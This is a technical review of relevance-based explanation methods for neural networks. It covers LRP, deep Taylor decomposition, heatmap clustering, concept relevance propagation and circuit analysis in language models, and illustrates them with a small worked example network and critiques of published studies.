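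DynamicLRP has rules for 47 operations, which covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for text, images and audio. This shows that it can run on many kinds of model, but not that its explanations are good for all of them. To test the explanations, Lee and Millan Arias blurred parts of images in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and measured the area between the two resulting curves. A larger area is better, and a random order should score about zero.

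| Method | Vision transformer | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| DynamicLRP | 1.46 | 1.77 |
| Earlier LRP software | 1.46 | 1.69 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | Not reported | 1.50 |
| Gradient times input | −0.003 | Not reported |
| Random order | −0.023 | −0.002 |

On the vision transformer, gradient times input did about as well as chance, so LRP's success there came from its special rules. The tie between the two LRP programs is less informative, because Lee and Millan Arias set up DynamicLRP to behave like AttnLRP. They also contradict themselves about which image set they used for each model, though each column still compares methods on the same images.

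They also tested two language models that answer questions by picking out a passage of text. The most relevant token (a word or piece of a word) fell within the model's own answer in 97.5% of cases for one model and 98.6% for the other. The lower figures in their abstract, 93.7% and 95.1%, are for how often it fell within the correct answer. The model's own answer is the better comparison for testing faithfulness, because a faithful explanation of a wrong answer should point to what the model relied on. The test is still fairly easy, because it does not check whether LRP finds the words, in the question or elsewhere, that led the model to that passage.

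For a sum a + b, Lee and Millan Arias suggest that DynamicLRP divide relevance between a and b in proportion to their absolute sizes. This rule needs care because it gives both numbers relevance of the same sign even if one reduced the total, a problem Bach and colleagues warned about.

### Why the model chose the wrong word

A developer investigating a language model's mistake usually wants to know why the model scored the wrong token above the right one. LRP can explain this by starting from the difference between the two scores. Suppose the hidden units of the example network also fed a second output, g = 2·h1, and the network predicted whichever output was higher. At (2, 1), g is 6 and f is 5, so it would predict g. The basic rule gives x1 and x2 relevances of 4 and 2 for g, and 6 and −1 for f. For the difference g − f, which is 1, the relevances of x1 and x2 are −2 and 3. So g scored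 higher than f because of x2, although x1 has the higher relevance for each output on its own.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied this idea to the failures of small language models on tests of instruction following, mathematics, coding and multi-step tasks. In one case, a user asked for a travel itinerary without commas, but the model used a comma where it could have written "and". The researchers used AttnLRP to divide the difference between the model's scores for the comma and for "and" among the tokens of the prompt. The word "commas" in the instruction counted against writing a comma in a larger model but not in the smallest one.

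To check the method, they masked the most relevant tokens in 60 failures until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. AttnLRP needed 1.7 masked tokens on average. CP-LRP, an earlier variant for transformers, needed 2.0, and a plain gradient needed 3.7 and failed in a few cases. This is good evidence that LRP finds tokens the error depends on. It does not show that the model then gave the right answer, because the test required only that it stop preferring the wrong one.

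Tan and colleagues also applied the method only to failures where replacing a wrong token with a correct one would put the model back on track. They found such a pair of tokens in 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark. Even with a pair, many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained. For instance, when a model continued "(1.0175)²⁰ ≈ 1.4" with the wrong digit, knowing which tokens mattered did not show how it had miscalculated the power.

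Their comparison of model sizes is harder to interpret. On failures of the smallest model, larger models had more negative relevance, meaning that more of the prompt counted against the error. Tan and colleagues see this as evidence of real improvement in the larger models. But the shift is partly arithmetic, because LRP divides up the difference between the two scores, and that difference turns negative once a model prefers the correct token. The shift in relevance for particular words, such as "commas", is more informative than the shift in the total.

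*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for finding the internal components that a language model needs for a task. The paper's own method, which learns a ranking of the components by training on many examples, beat AttnLRP and every other method tested. But it requires a training run and explains performance on a task, while LRP can explain one output with a single backward pass. A developer with one puzzling error and no set of similar examples would still have reason to use LRP.

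### What LRP explains and who can use it

LRP explains one output score, or the difference between two, for one input. The user can choose a score other than the one for the model's actual answer, but the explanation still applies only to that input. LRP is therefore a local method. Averaging or clustering many heatmaps is a further analysis that uses LRP scores as data.

The intended effect is less settled, but a heatmap on its own best suits developers who are checking a model. Samek and Müller suggest that developers need every detail, including negative evidence, while ordinary users may prefer a coarse picture of the important regions. They describe an image classifier that recognised horses partly by a copyright mark on the photographs, a fault that a single heatmap can expose. A developer who sees the mark highlighted can remove it and run the model again to confirm that the model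 relied on it.

LRP also suits developers because they have the access it needs to the network's layers and because it is fast enough to check thousands of cases. In the comparison by Samek and colleagues, it produced about 204 explanations per second for VGG-16, against 6 for integrated gradients and 2 for occlusion.

Some developers use relevance scores without anyone looking at a heatmap. In *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, Allouche and Keshet (2026) use them on models that answer questions about images and sometimes describe things that are not there. Their program adjusts the model's internal values as it writes, so that more relevance goes to the image and less to the text. In one model, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 52% to 42.7%, though the captions also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects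 that were present. This benefit comes from changing the model, not anyone's understanding of it, so it does not count as an effect of explanation.

There is much less evidence that people can read the heatmaps correctly. Samek and colleagues used the file size of a compressed heatmap as a rough measure of how easy it is to interpret. Occlusion produced the smallest files and integrated gradients the largest, with LRP in between. The measure is weak because a blank image would have the smallest file and so score best.

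The study by Tan and colleagues offers a more direct hint. Two annotators judged separately whether the heatmaps, or more detailed graphs of how relevance flowed between layers, explained each failure. At first they agreed on only 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. After discussing their criteria, they agreed on 88% of the coding cases. If people who study these explanations need to agree on how to read them, a refused loan applicant is unlikely to understand one without help. An applicant at (2, 1) might reasonably think a relevance of 6 means that the score would fall by 6 without x1, when it would fall by only 4. Only experiments with laypeople can show how often they make such mistakes and whether a better display would prevent them.

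## Deep Taylor decomposition: a derivation of the relevance rules and its limits

LRP's rules differ on whether x2 counts for or against the score at (2, 1), so users need a reason to prefer one of them. Montavon, Bach and colleagues thought the choice among rules had so far been mainly heuristic. To provide a firmer basis, they derived rules from the Taylor expansion in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015; published in a journal in 2017).

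### Expanding a function at a root point

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a reference point r. It starts from the function's value at r and adds, for each input, the slope at r times the distance from r:

f(x) ≈ f(r) + sum over i of (slope for xi at r) · (xi − ri)

If r is a root point, f(r) is zero, and the terms of the sum have to account for the whole output. Each term becomes the relevance of one input:

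Ri = (slope for xi at r) · (xi − ri)

Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a building. A good root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred and the trees and sky untouched. The two pictures differ only where the building stands, so only those pixels can receive relevance. More formally, a good root point is close to the input, and ideally it is the nearest root point.

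A single Taylor expansion of a whole network rarely works well. The search for the nearest root requires many runs of the network and may fail. Even if it finds a root, the scores may not add up to the output, because the expansion treats the slope as constant between the root and the input. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, also note that the nearest root in a deep network may be an adversarial example, which differs from the input in ways that mean nothing to a person.

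The example network shows part of the problem. Its only root among the allowed inputs is (0, 0), where its two rules meet. The slopes that apply when x1 exceeds x2 are 3 and −1, and they give relevances of 6 and −1 at (2, 1). The other rule's slopes are 1 and 1, and they give relevances of 2 and 1, which leaves 2 of the 5 points unexplained.

### One expansion for each unit

Deep Taylor decomposition works backwards from the output and expands the relevance of each unit separately, as a function of the units just below it. These functions are much simpler than the whole network, so their roots are easier to find. At (2, 1), the method goes as follows:

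1. The output is h1 + 2·h2. Neither hidden unit can be negative, so the only root is h1 = h2 = 0. The slopes are 1 and 2, which gives h1 a relevance of 3 and h2 a relevance of 2.
2. The relevance of h1 is ReLU(x1 + x2). Its only allowed root is (0, 0), and its slopes are 1 and 1. It passes 2 to x1 and 1 to x2.
3. The relevance of h2 is 2·ReLU(x1 − x2). Every point where x1 = x2 is a root. At (1, 1), the slopes are 2 and −2 and the distances are 1 and 0, so h2 passes 2 to x1 and nothing to x2.
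4. The totals are 4 for x1 and 1 for x2.

A ReLU unit has a kink at its root, and the method uses the slope from the side where the unit is active.

In a deeper network, the relevance of a hidden unit also depends on the layers above it. Montavon and colleagues write it as the unit's value times a factor they treat as constant. For h2 the factor is always 2, but in deeper networks it varies with the input. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, object that the theory equates relevance with a unit's value, which is true only at the top. This is slightly unfair, because the deep version only needs relevance to be proportional to the unit's value. Sixt and Landgraf make the stronger objection that the factor can be constant only if the root and the input lie in a region where the network's slopes stay the same.

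The theory also requires biases of zero or less, so that a unit without any input stays off. Ready-made image classifiers have some positive biases, and Montavon and colleagues let these absorb some of the relevance. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) names the treatment of biases and the choice of root as the two core design choices in the method.

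### The rules for three kinds of input

Montavon and colleagues use three definitions to assess heatmaps:

- A heatmap method is conservative if the scores add up to the output for every input.
- It is positive if no score is ever below zero.
- It is consistent if it is both conservative and positive.

When the output is zero, a consistent method returns a heatmap of all zeros, whereas one that is only conservative could return positive and negative scores that cancel out.

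The choice of root depends on which inputs are possible, and each kind of input leads to a different rule. In the table, wij is the weight from input i to unit j. wij⁺ is the weight if positive and zero otherwise, and wij⁻ is the weight if negative and zero otherwise.

| Possible inputs | How the method looks for a root | Unit j divides its relevance in proportion to | x1 and x2 at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
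| Any number (w² rule) | Takes the nearest root anywhere | wij² | 2.5 and 2.5 |
| Zero or more (z⁺ rule) | Lowers only the inputs with positive weights | xi·wij⁺ | 4 and 1 |
| Between limits li and hi (boxed rule) | Moves inputs with positive weights towards li and those with negative weights towards hi | xi·wij − li·wij⁺ − hi·wij⁻ | 2.8 and 2.2, for limits of 0 and 4 |

The w² rule suits the example network poorly, because its root for h1 is (0.5, −0.5) and inputs cannot be negative. It also splits each hidden unit's score evenly among the inputs, since all the weights into a hidden unit have the same size.

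The z⁺ rule is the same as LRP's alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0. The basic LRP rule also follows from this approach if the search for a root runs in a straight line from the input to zero, but that rule can give negative scores. Like the epsilon rule, the boxed rule adds terms to a denominator, though it does so to keep the scores positive. Taylor expansions also underlie recent LRP rules for attention, according to *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025).

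Montavon and colleagues prove that all three rules in the table are consistent for networks with one hidden layer. They concede that consistency is a weak requirement, which a method could meet by assigning the whole output to the first pixel of every image. Positivity also assumes that the model has no evidence against its output, which is false at (2, 1), where x2 reduces h2.

Montavon and colleagues' experiments mostly confirm the mathematics. They trained a small network to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. A single expansion at the nearest root lost much of the relevance, while deep Taylor decomposition kept all of it and put most of it on the right digit. In photographs, its heatmaps marked a shark's fin and a motorcycle's wheels, but they judged the heatmaps by eye and did not test whether the classifiers relied on those parts. They found that LRP's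 heatmaps were sharper and marked less of the irrelevant background, although the best LRP settings varied between models.

### Different roots, different explanations

The choice of (1, 1) as the root for h2 was only one possibility. Any point (r, r) will do, and h2 then passes 4 − 2r to x1 and 2r − 2 to x2. Adding the 2 and 1 from h1 gives

relevance of x1 = 6 − 2r

relevance of x2 = 2r − 1

These add up to 5 whatever r is. Several familiar methods correspond to particular values of r:

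| Root for h2 | Relevance of x1 | Relevance of x2 | Method with the same scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 6 | −1 | Basic LRP rule, gradient times input |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 5 | 0 | Shapley values |
| (0.67, 0.67) | 4.67 | 0.33 | Gamma rule with γ = 1 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 1 | z⁺ rule |
| (1.6, 1.6) | 2.8 | 2.2 | Boxed rule with limits of 0 and 4 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 3 | Boxed rule as the upper limit grows without bound |

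So whether x2 counts for the output, against it or not at all depends on a reference point that a heatmap does not display. If the lender raised the upper limit from 4 to 10, the boxed rule would give x1 about 2.36 and x2 about 2.64, so x2 would now rank above x1, although neither the applicant nor the network had changed. Requiring each unit to pass back only non-negative shares excludes 6 and −1, but it still allows 4 and 1, 2 and 3, and every result between them.

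The scores differ because each root represents a different comparison. The root (1, 1) compares the applicant with someone who has a lower x1 and the same x2, so all of h2's relevance goes to x1. The root (2, 2) compares them with someone who has the same x1 and a higher x2, so it all goes to x2. Either comparison is reasonable, but the totals can mix comparisons that do not belong together. When x2 scores 3, 1 point comes through h1 because x2 is higher than 0, and 2 points come through h2 because x2 is lower than 2, but the total does not show this.

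*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of such methods to researchers' unstated choices. The limits on the inputs are one such choice in deep Taylor decomposition, so researchers should report these limits along with the rules.

Removing inputs does not settle the choice of root. Setting x1 to zero lowers f by 4, and setting x2 to zero raises it by 1. The scores 4 and 1 therefore match only the effect of removing x1, and the scores 6 and −1 match only the effect of removing x2. The scores 2 and 3 match neither effect and put the inputs in the wrong order. No root could match both, because the scores would have to be 4 and −1, which add up to 3 instead of 5. The inputs interact, so the effects of removing them one at a time do not add up to the output, and conservation forces the method to include the remaining 2 in the inputs' scores.

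### Heatmaps that stay the same for another class

An image classifier computes a score for every class, and a user can request a heatmap for any class. Gu and colleagues produced heatmaps for three well-known classifiers, using the z⁺ rule in every layer after the first. For each photograph, the heatmaps for the three most likely classes and for a random group of ten others were almost identical.

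Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found the same problem in more methods. For one photograph, the z⁺ heatmaps for VGG-16's "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" scores were practically indistinguishable. They also replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, starting with the last layer. That layer determines which class scores highest, so the output changed, but the heatmaps from deep Taylor decomposition and several related methods stayed nearly the same, apart from an occasional reversal of sign.

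This happens because the z⁺ rule passes back only non-negative shares, which even out differences from layer to layer. Suppose each layer has two units. The first always passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second passes 40% and 60%. One layer down, the first unit has 70% of the relevance if it all started at the first unit above, and 40% if it all started at the second. After two layers the figures are 61% and 52%, and after five they differ by only about 0.2 percentage points. The choice of class affects only where the relevance starts, so its influence fades in the same way.

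Sixt and colleagues prove a general version of this under fairly mild conditions. As the number of layers grows, every starting point leads to the same pattern of relevance, and only its overall size can differ. Programs usually rescale heatmaps before displaying them, which removes that difference too. Conservation does not prevent this, because two heatmaps with the same pattern can each add up to the score of their own class.

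Negative shares can prevent this. Under the basic LRP rule at (2, 1), h1 passes back 67% and 33% of its relevance, but h2 passes back 200% and −100%, so the two remain easy to tell apart. The basic rule and DeepLIFT were the exceptions in the tests, but the basic rule brings back the noise that other rules reduce. Combining the basic rule in the last layers with the z⁺ rule in the convolutional layers helped only partly. With VGG-16, it mostly changed the brightness of whole regions, and the problem remained in ResNet-50.

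Gu and colleagues had offered another explanation, that the same units are active whichever class the user asks about. This seems less convincing, because the plain gradient depends on the same active units and does change with the class. As a remedy, they subtracted a heatmap for the opposite of the class, such as "non-zebra" for "zebra". This makes small differences visible, but Sixt and colleagues note that it does not stop the heatmaps from converging.

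### How little the theory rules out

Sixt and Landgraf later asked whether the theory itself was at fault, and proved that if the roots stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the method multiplies the network's ordinary gradient by the distance from the root. With roots at zero, this is gradient times input, as in the first row of the table of roots. In that case the theory adds nothing to the simpler method, although part of its purpose was to find something more stable than the gradient.

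If the roots move with the input, the explanation can change almost arbitrarily. Suppose the relevance of a hidden unit is a − r, where a is the unit's value and r is its root. To pass relevance to the layer below, the method uses the slope of a − r with respect to a. The slope is 1 if the root stays fixed and 0.5 if the root moves half as fast as a. If the root moves twice as fast as a, the slope is −1, which reverses the sign of the relevance the unit passes down. The general theory does not restrict how roots move, so Sixt and Landgraf conclude that it could justify any explanation.

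This conclusion applies to the theory in its most general form, but Montavon and colleagues recommend roots that are possible inputs, lie close by and reduce the relevance to zero. These recommendations help but still leave a wide choice, even in the example, which has only one hidden layer.

The rules can also break a condition of the Taylor expansion. For a ReLU network, a first-order expansion is reliable only if the root lies in the same linear region as the input. A linear region is a connected set of inputs at which the network has the same slopes. Sixt and Landgraf calculated the roots for 1,000 random inputs to an untrained network with three layers of ten units. Under the gamma rule with γ = 1, the network had the same slopes as at the input for only 38.7% of the roots, and none of the rules they tested reached 100%. For about 14% of the gamma rule's roots, the network's output was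 the same as for the input, so a comparison with them cannot explain that output.

The untrained network shows that the rules do not guarantee valid roots, but it cannot show how often they produce invalid ones in practice. Even valid roots can give different scores. In the example network, every root in the table lies on the edge of the region where x1 exceeds x2, so the expansion is exact each time, but the scores still disagree.

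### Replies from the method's defenders

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) doubted that the convergence matters much in practice. They tested a network that answers questions about computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, such as what colour a certain object is. The plain background contains no useful information, so a good heatmap should put its relevance on the object the question is about. LRP did best with the rules that deep Taylor decomposition recommends (the z⁺ rule in the hidden layers and the boxed rule at the input). On simple questions, it put an average of 85% of the relevance on the right object, compared with 71% for integrated gradients and 43% for gradient times input. Arras and colleagues picked the best settings for each method on these same questions, so all the figures are probably a little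 too high.

Arras and colleagues suggested that convergence might become a problem only in very deep networks, since theirs had 12 layers. But Sixt and colleagues had already measured almost complete convergence in a network with six. Arras and colleagues also argued that similar heatmaps for different classes are expected, because an image classifier detects the same features whatever the class and combines them only at the end. The features are shared, but the last layer can count the same feature for one class and against another, and an explanation of a class score should reflect that.

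Sixt and Landgraf tried to reproduce the result by training the same kind of network to almost the same accuracy and comparing 1,000 heatmaps made with the z⁺ rule. The heatmaps changed when they asked a different question about the picture, but did not visibly change when they explained a wrong answer to the original question. This is because the network combines the question with the image features partway through, so the question influences which units become active before the backward pass begins. A heatmap can therefore highlight the right object without showing why the network's output was "cube" instead of "sphere". The high scores that Arras and colleagues reported may be correct, but they only measure whether a heatmap highlights the right object.

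Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticised the randomisation test. They first object that it gives noise an excellent score, because a heatmap of random dots changes completely each time it is recomputed. They also point out that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the output cannot depend on it, whatever the upper layers do. Strongly active units will probably still contribute the most after randomisation. In ResNet networks, connections that skip a layer can keep the output much the same even if that layer's weights are random, and a faithful heatmap should then stay much the same too.

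In removal tests that Binder and colleagues ran on 1,000 photographs, several versions of LRP clearly beat gradient-based methods that had done better under randomisation. They still agree that an explanation should respond to changes in a model's weights, but they would use randomisation only to check whether a heatmap responds at all, not to rank methods by how much it changes.

This is a convincing case against such rankings, but it does not apply to the comparison between classes, where a user requests heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" from the same trained network and nothing is randomised.

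In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) prove that these methods approximately reproduce the input in a random network with one large hidden layer. They interpret the heatmaps as showing what input information the network uses, not how much each input mattered. This could reconcile the two sides, since it would explain why the heatmaps look sensible, do well in removal tests and survive randomisation. But an untrained network has not learned to use any information for a decision, so a heatmap that reproduces the input is weak evidence of what a trained network relies on.

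### What deep Taylor decomposition explains

Montavon and colleagues state that they interpret predictions for individual data points, unlike researchers who seek a general understanding of a trained model. Deep Taylor decomposition is therefore intended as a local method, like LRP. The w² rule is also local. Although it divides each hidden unit's relevance in proportions that depend only on the weights, the amount of relevance to be divided differs from input to input.

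However, a heatmap that changes with the input still does not explain a class's score if it stays the same whichever class the user asks about. It then describes the input and how the lower layers respond to it. A local method therefore has to depend on the chosen output as well as the input, and the z⁺ rule can fail this condition in deep networks.

Two classes may really depend on the same evidence in the same way, and their heatmaps should then be similar. Similar heatmaps are a fault if the evidence counts for one class and against the other. For example, at (2, 1), removing x2 lowers the second output, g = 2·h1, from 6 to 4 but raises f from 5 to 6, so x2 counts for g and against f. The z⁺ rule gives x2 a positive relevance for both, 2 for g and 1 for f, while the basic rule gives it 2 for g and −1 for f. With only one hidden layer, the z⁺ heatmaps are not yet identical, but they already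 hide the most important difference between the two outputs, which is the sign of x2's effect.

This also limits how the method could affect its users. A z⁺ heatmap might still help a developer notice that a network responds to a copyright mark, but it would not show whether the mark affects the score for "horse". If the heatmap would look the same for "dog", it cannot help anyone decide whether to accept "cat", so appropriate reliance is not a plausible effect. Before showing a heatmap to anyone, developers can check for this problem by running the backward pass again for the second most likely class and comparing the results.

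## From many single outputs to the whole model

LRP and deep Taylor decomposition explain one output at a time, but developers and auditors often want to know how a model behaves in general. For that, they can explain many outputs and combine the results. The simplest way is to average them, but this can go wrong, as the example network shows.

Under the basic LRP rule, the relevance of x1 is 6 at (2, 1) and 1 at (1, 2), an average of 3.5. The relevance of x2 is −1 at the first point and 2 at the second, an average of 0.5. Someone who saw only the averages would think that x2 always counts slightly in favour of the score, when its relevance actually changes sign. Checking conservation would not reveal this, because the two averages still add up to the average output of 4.

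The average also depends on the mix of cases. With two applicants at (2, 1) for every one at (1, 2), the average for x2 would be zero. Ignoring the signs gives an average of 1.5 for x2, which shows that x2 matters but still hides its change of direction.

### When averages work

Photographs add another problem, because the same kind of evidence can appear in different places. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural network that recognises some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. Its average heatmap highlights only the centre of the image. Averaging worked better for a classifier that relied on a source tag in the corner of many horse photographs. The tag was usually in the same area, so it remained visible in the average heatmap.

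Researchers can also average over objects instead of positions. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained six networks to play the video game Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock down a wall. They saved 200 versions of each network during training and measured how much relevance fell on each object in the same recorded frames. Relevance grew first on the ball, then on the paddle and, after about 50 rounds of training, on the tunnels at the sides of the wall, through which a skilled player sends the ball to score quickly. This average is informative because it follows each object around the screen, but the researchers had to choose the objects in advance, so they could not have found an unsuspected source tag this way.

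### Clustering heatmaps

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in the same paper, looks for groups of similar heatmaps without a list of objects. It has four steps:

1. Use LRP to make a heatmap for every image of interest, such as all the horse images in a test set.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, for example 20 by 20 squares.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it, and look for groups with many links inside them and few links between them.
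4. Estimate the number of groups and show examples from each one to a person.

The estimate in step 4 comes from the matrix L = D − W, where W records which heatmaps are linked and D records how many links each heatmap has. This matrix has one eigenvalue of zero for each completely separate group, and eigenvalues close to zero for groups with only a few links between them. If the first four eigenvalues are small and the fifth is much larger, there are probably four groups.

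For the horse classifier, SpRAy found four groups of images. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other signs of a riding competition. In the other two, it relied on the source tag, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse images. The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older type that is not a neural network. SpRAy found only one clear group for a neural network tested on the same images.

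Ordinary test scores would not have revealed the difference, because the two models scored 80.5% and 81.6% on horses. The researchers confirmed it by editing images. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer classified it as a horse, while the neural network's output barely changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector model classified it as a horse.

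The horse case is good evidence about the classifier but weaker evidence for SpRAy, because the researchers had already noticed the tag in individual heatmaps. The neural network's aeroplane images were a better test. The network needed square images, so the software filled the empty borders by repeating the pixels at the edge, which for aeroplanes were mostly plain blue sky. SpRAy revealed that the network used these borders to recognise aeroplanes, which nobody had noticed when inspecting heatmaps by hand. Changing how the software filled the borders strongly affected the network's output.

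SpRAy groups heatmaps by where the relevance falls, which doesn't always match what the model detects. The source tag formed two groups only because it sat in different places in upright and wide photographs. Two different features in the same place might end up in one group. SpRAy doesn't name the groups, so a person has to look at the images and decide, for example, that a group is about hurdles.

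Clustering would work very well for the example network. The relevance of x2 is negative when x1 exceeds x2 and positive otherwise (unless x2 is zero), so the two clusters would match the network's two rules.

### Sending relevance through one internal unit

Clustering shows which outputs have similar explanations but not which internal units produce them. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with concept relevance propagation (CRP). CRP propagates relevance backwards through the network as LRP does, but at a chosen layer it sets the relevance of every unit the user has not selected to zero. The heatmap then shows only the relevance that passed through the selected units.

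| Input | Through h1 only | Through h2 only | Ordinary LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 and 1 | 4 and −2 | 6 and −1 |
| (1, 2) | 1 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 2 |

The table gives the relevances of x1 and x2 in the example network. All the negative relevance of x2 comes through h2, so a developer can see which unit causes the change of sign.

Each of these results explains only one output. To find out what a unit does more generally, Achtibat and colleagues search a dataset for the images in which the unit has the most relevance for a given class. The older approach is to pick the images that activate the unit most strongly, but a unit can be active without affecting the output. At (2, 1), for instance, h2 is active but has no relevance for the second output, g = 2·h1.

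They tried this on the image classifier VGG-16 with a photograph of a safe that had a watermark across it. Images chosen by activation suggested that the filters responding to the watermark detected white strokes, while images chosen by relevance suggested that the network used these filters to detect written characters. When the researchers switched off the 20 most relevant filters one after another, the network still recognised the safe, so the watermark had helped but was not essential.

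They then looked for other classes that relied on one of these filters, number 361. Photographs of whistles, mops and can openers had similar watermarks, which the network also used. But the same filter helped it to recognise a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web. Deleting the filter would therefore remove legitimate evidence along with the fault, and a developer who had seen only the safe would not have known this.

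A filter's role can also depend on the output. Achtibat and colleagues found several filters that all responded to buttons or keys and looked redundant. For the class "remote control", the filters for round buttons had positive relevance and the filter for keyboard keys had negative relevance. For "laptop computer", the signs were almost the opposite. Saying that a filter detects keys is therefore an incomplete explanation, because it leaves out which classes the keys count for or against.

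In a test of whether people could use the explanations, groups of 25 online workers, one group for each method, judged whether a black border around an image had influenced the classifier. With CRP, they said yes in 89% of the cases where it had, and no in 73% of the cases where it had not. The next best method, Grad-CAM, which makes coarse heatmaps, achieved 75% and 53%. Integrated gradients did little better than guessing, but the people who saw those heatmaps were the most confident. CRP also received the lowest ratings for clarity, so perceived understanding did not match tested understanding. The task was easier than real debugging, because the workers already knew which fault to look for.

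### Neurons that matter for one language

Dataset-level relevance can also identify neurons directly, without any images for people to inspect. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, used it to look for neurons that the language model LLaMA2-7B needs for English, Chinese or Vietnamese. They ran LRP on many texts in each language and recorded the relevance of every neuron for every text. They did not add up or average these scores to choose the neurons. Instead, they used kurtosis, which is high when a few extreme values account for most of the variation:

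kurtosis = average of (R − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

Here R is a neuron's relevance for one text, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of R over the texts. Le and Li selected neurons with high kurtosis for one language and low kurtosis for the others.

This is a questionable way to find the neurons a model needs for a language. A neuron with a relevance of 10 for one text and 0 for 99 others has a kurtosis of about 98. A neuron with a relevance of 4 for half the texts and 6 for the rest has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value, even though it is relevant to every text. Le and Li use the selection only to find candidates, which they test by setting the neurons' outputs to zero and measuring the model's accuracy.

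| Neurons switched off | English test | Chinese test | Vietnamese test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Selected for English | 34.8% | 28.0% | 28.1% |
| Selected for Chinese | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Selected for Vietnamese | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| Random, same number as for Vietnamese | 44.9% | 32.7% | 36.0% |

The Vietnamese neurons clearly matter more than random ones, and switching them off hurt Vietnamese most. But English accuracy also fell by more than 10 points, so "Vietnamese neurons" would be a misleading name. Le and Li call them selective but not exclusive. The Chinese result is worse for the method, because switching off the neurons selected for Chinese hurt Vietnamese more than Chinese. The neurons selected for Chinese scored 0.08 on Le and Li's selectivity measure, against 0.15 for random ones, which contradicts their statement that CRANE did better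 in every setting.

### Relevance patching

CRANE uses intervention to check its candidates. In language models, researchers also use it to find circuits, which are groups of internal components that together carry out a task. The standard method is activation patching. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy one component's value from the second run into the first, and measure how much the output changes. Repeating this for every component is slow, so they often estimate the effect instead:

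estimated effect = average over prompt pairs of (value in second run − value in first run) · c

In attribution patching, c is the gradient of the output with respect to the component. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with the corresponding LRP factor, a component's relevance divided by its value. In the example network, the basic LRP rule would give the same result, because the factor equals the gradient. But in transformers, LRP has special rules for steps such as normalisation, where the gradient often gives poor estimates.

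They compared both estimates with real activation patching in eight language models, using 100 pairs of prompts. A typical prompt would be "After Ann and Tom went to the park, Ann gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Tom". The second prompt in each pair swapped the names. For one type of layer in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.956 for relevance patching and 0.006 for attribution patching. The improvement was smaller for attention layers.

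Relevance patching therefore averages over inputs, but it avoids the problem with the ships because its prompts come from templates. Words in a given position always have the same role, so averaging their scores is safe. In ordinary text, words in the same position can have different roles. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) criticise existing methods for assuming that a circuit is the same at every position in a text.

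Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used their method to find circuits for subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "has" or "have" after "The secretaries near the cars". They tested a circuit by fixing everything outside it at its average value and calculating how much of the model's performance remained:

share explained = (circuit alone − everything fixed) / (full model − everything fixed)

In a small model, a circuit of about 100 features (directions in the model's internal activity that often have a recognisable meaning) accounted for most of the performance on held-out sentences. This is better evidence for a general claim than a set of heatmaps, because the researchers tested the circuit on new sentences. But the claim covers only a few sentence patterns, and the method needs matched pairs of prompts and a single word to predict. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues leave free-form writing to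 future work.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph gives a more detailed picture of a computation, but for only one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one as follows:

1. Train a replacement model, in which more interpretable features take over the work of some of the original model's neurons.
2. Run the original model on one prompt and add corrections so that the replacement gives exactly the same output.
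3. Hold the attention weights and the divisors in normalisation fixed at their values for that prompt.
4. Draw an arrow from each feature to the later features it affects, with a strength equal to its value times the connecting weight.
5. Remove the features and arrows that contribute little to the output.

Step 4 resembles LRP because the strengths of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. The corrections and fixed values make the graph local. Ameisen and colleagues compare the result to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but may differ from it elsewhere. Without the corrections, their largest replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts.

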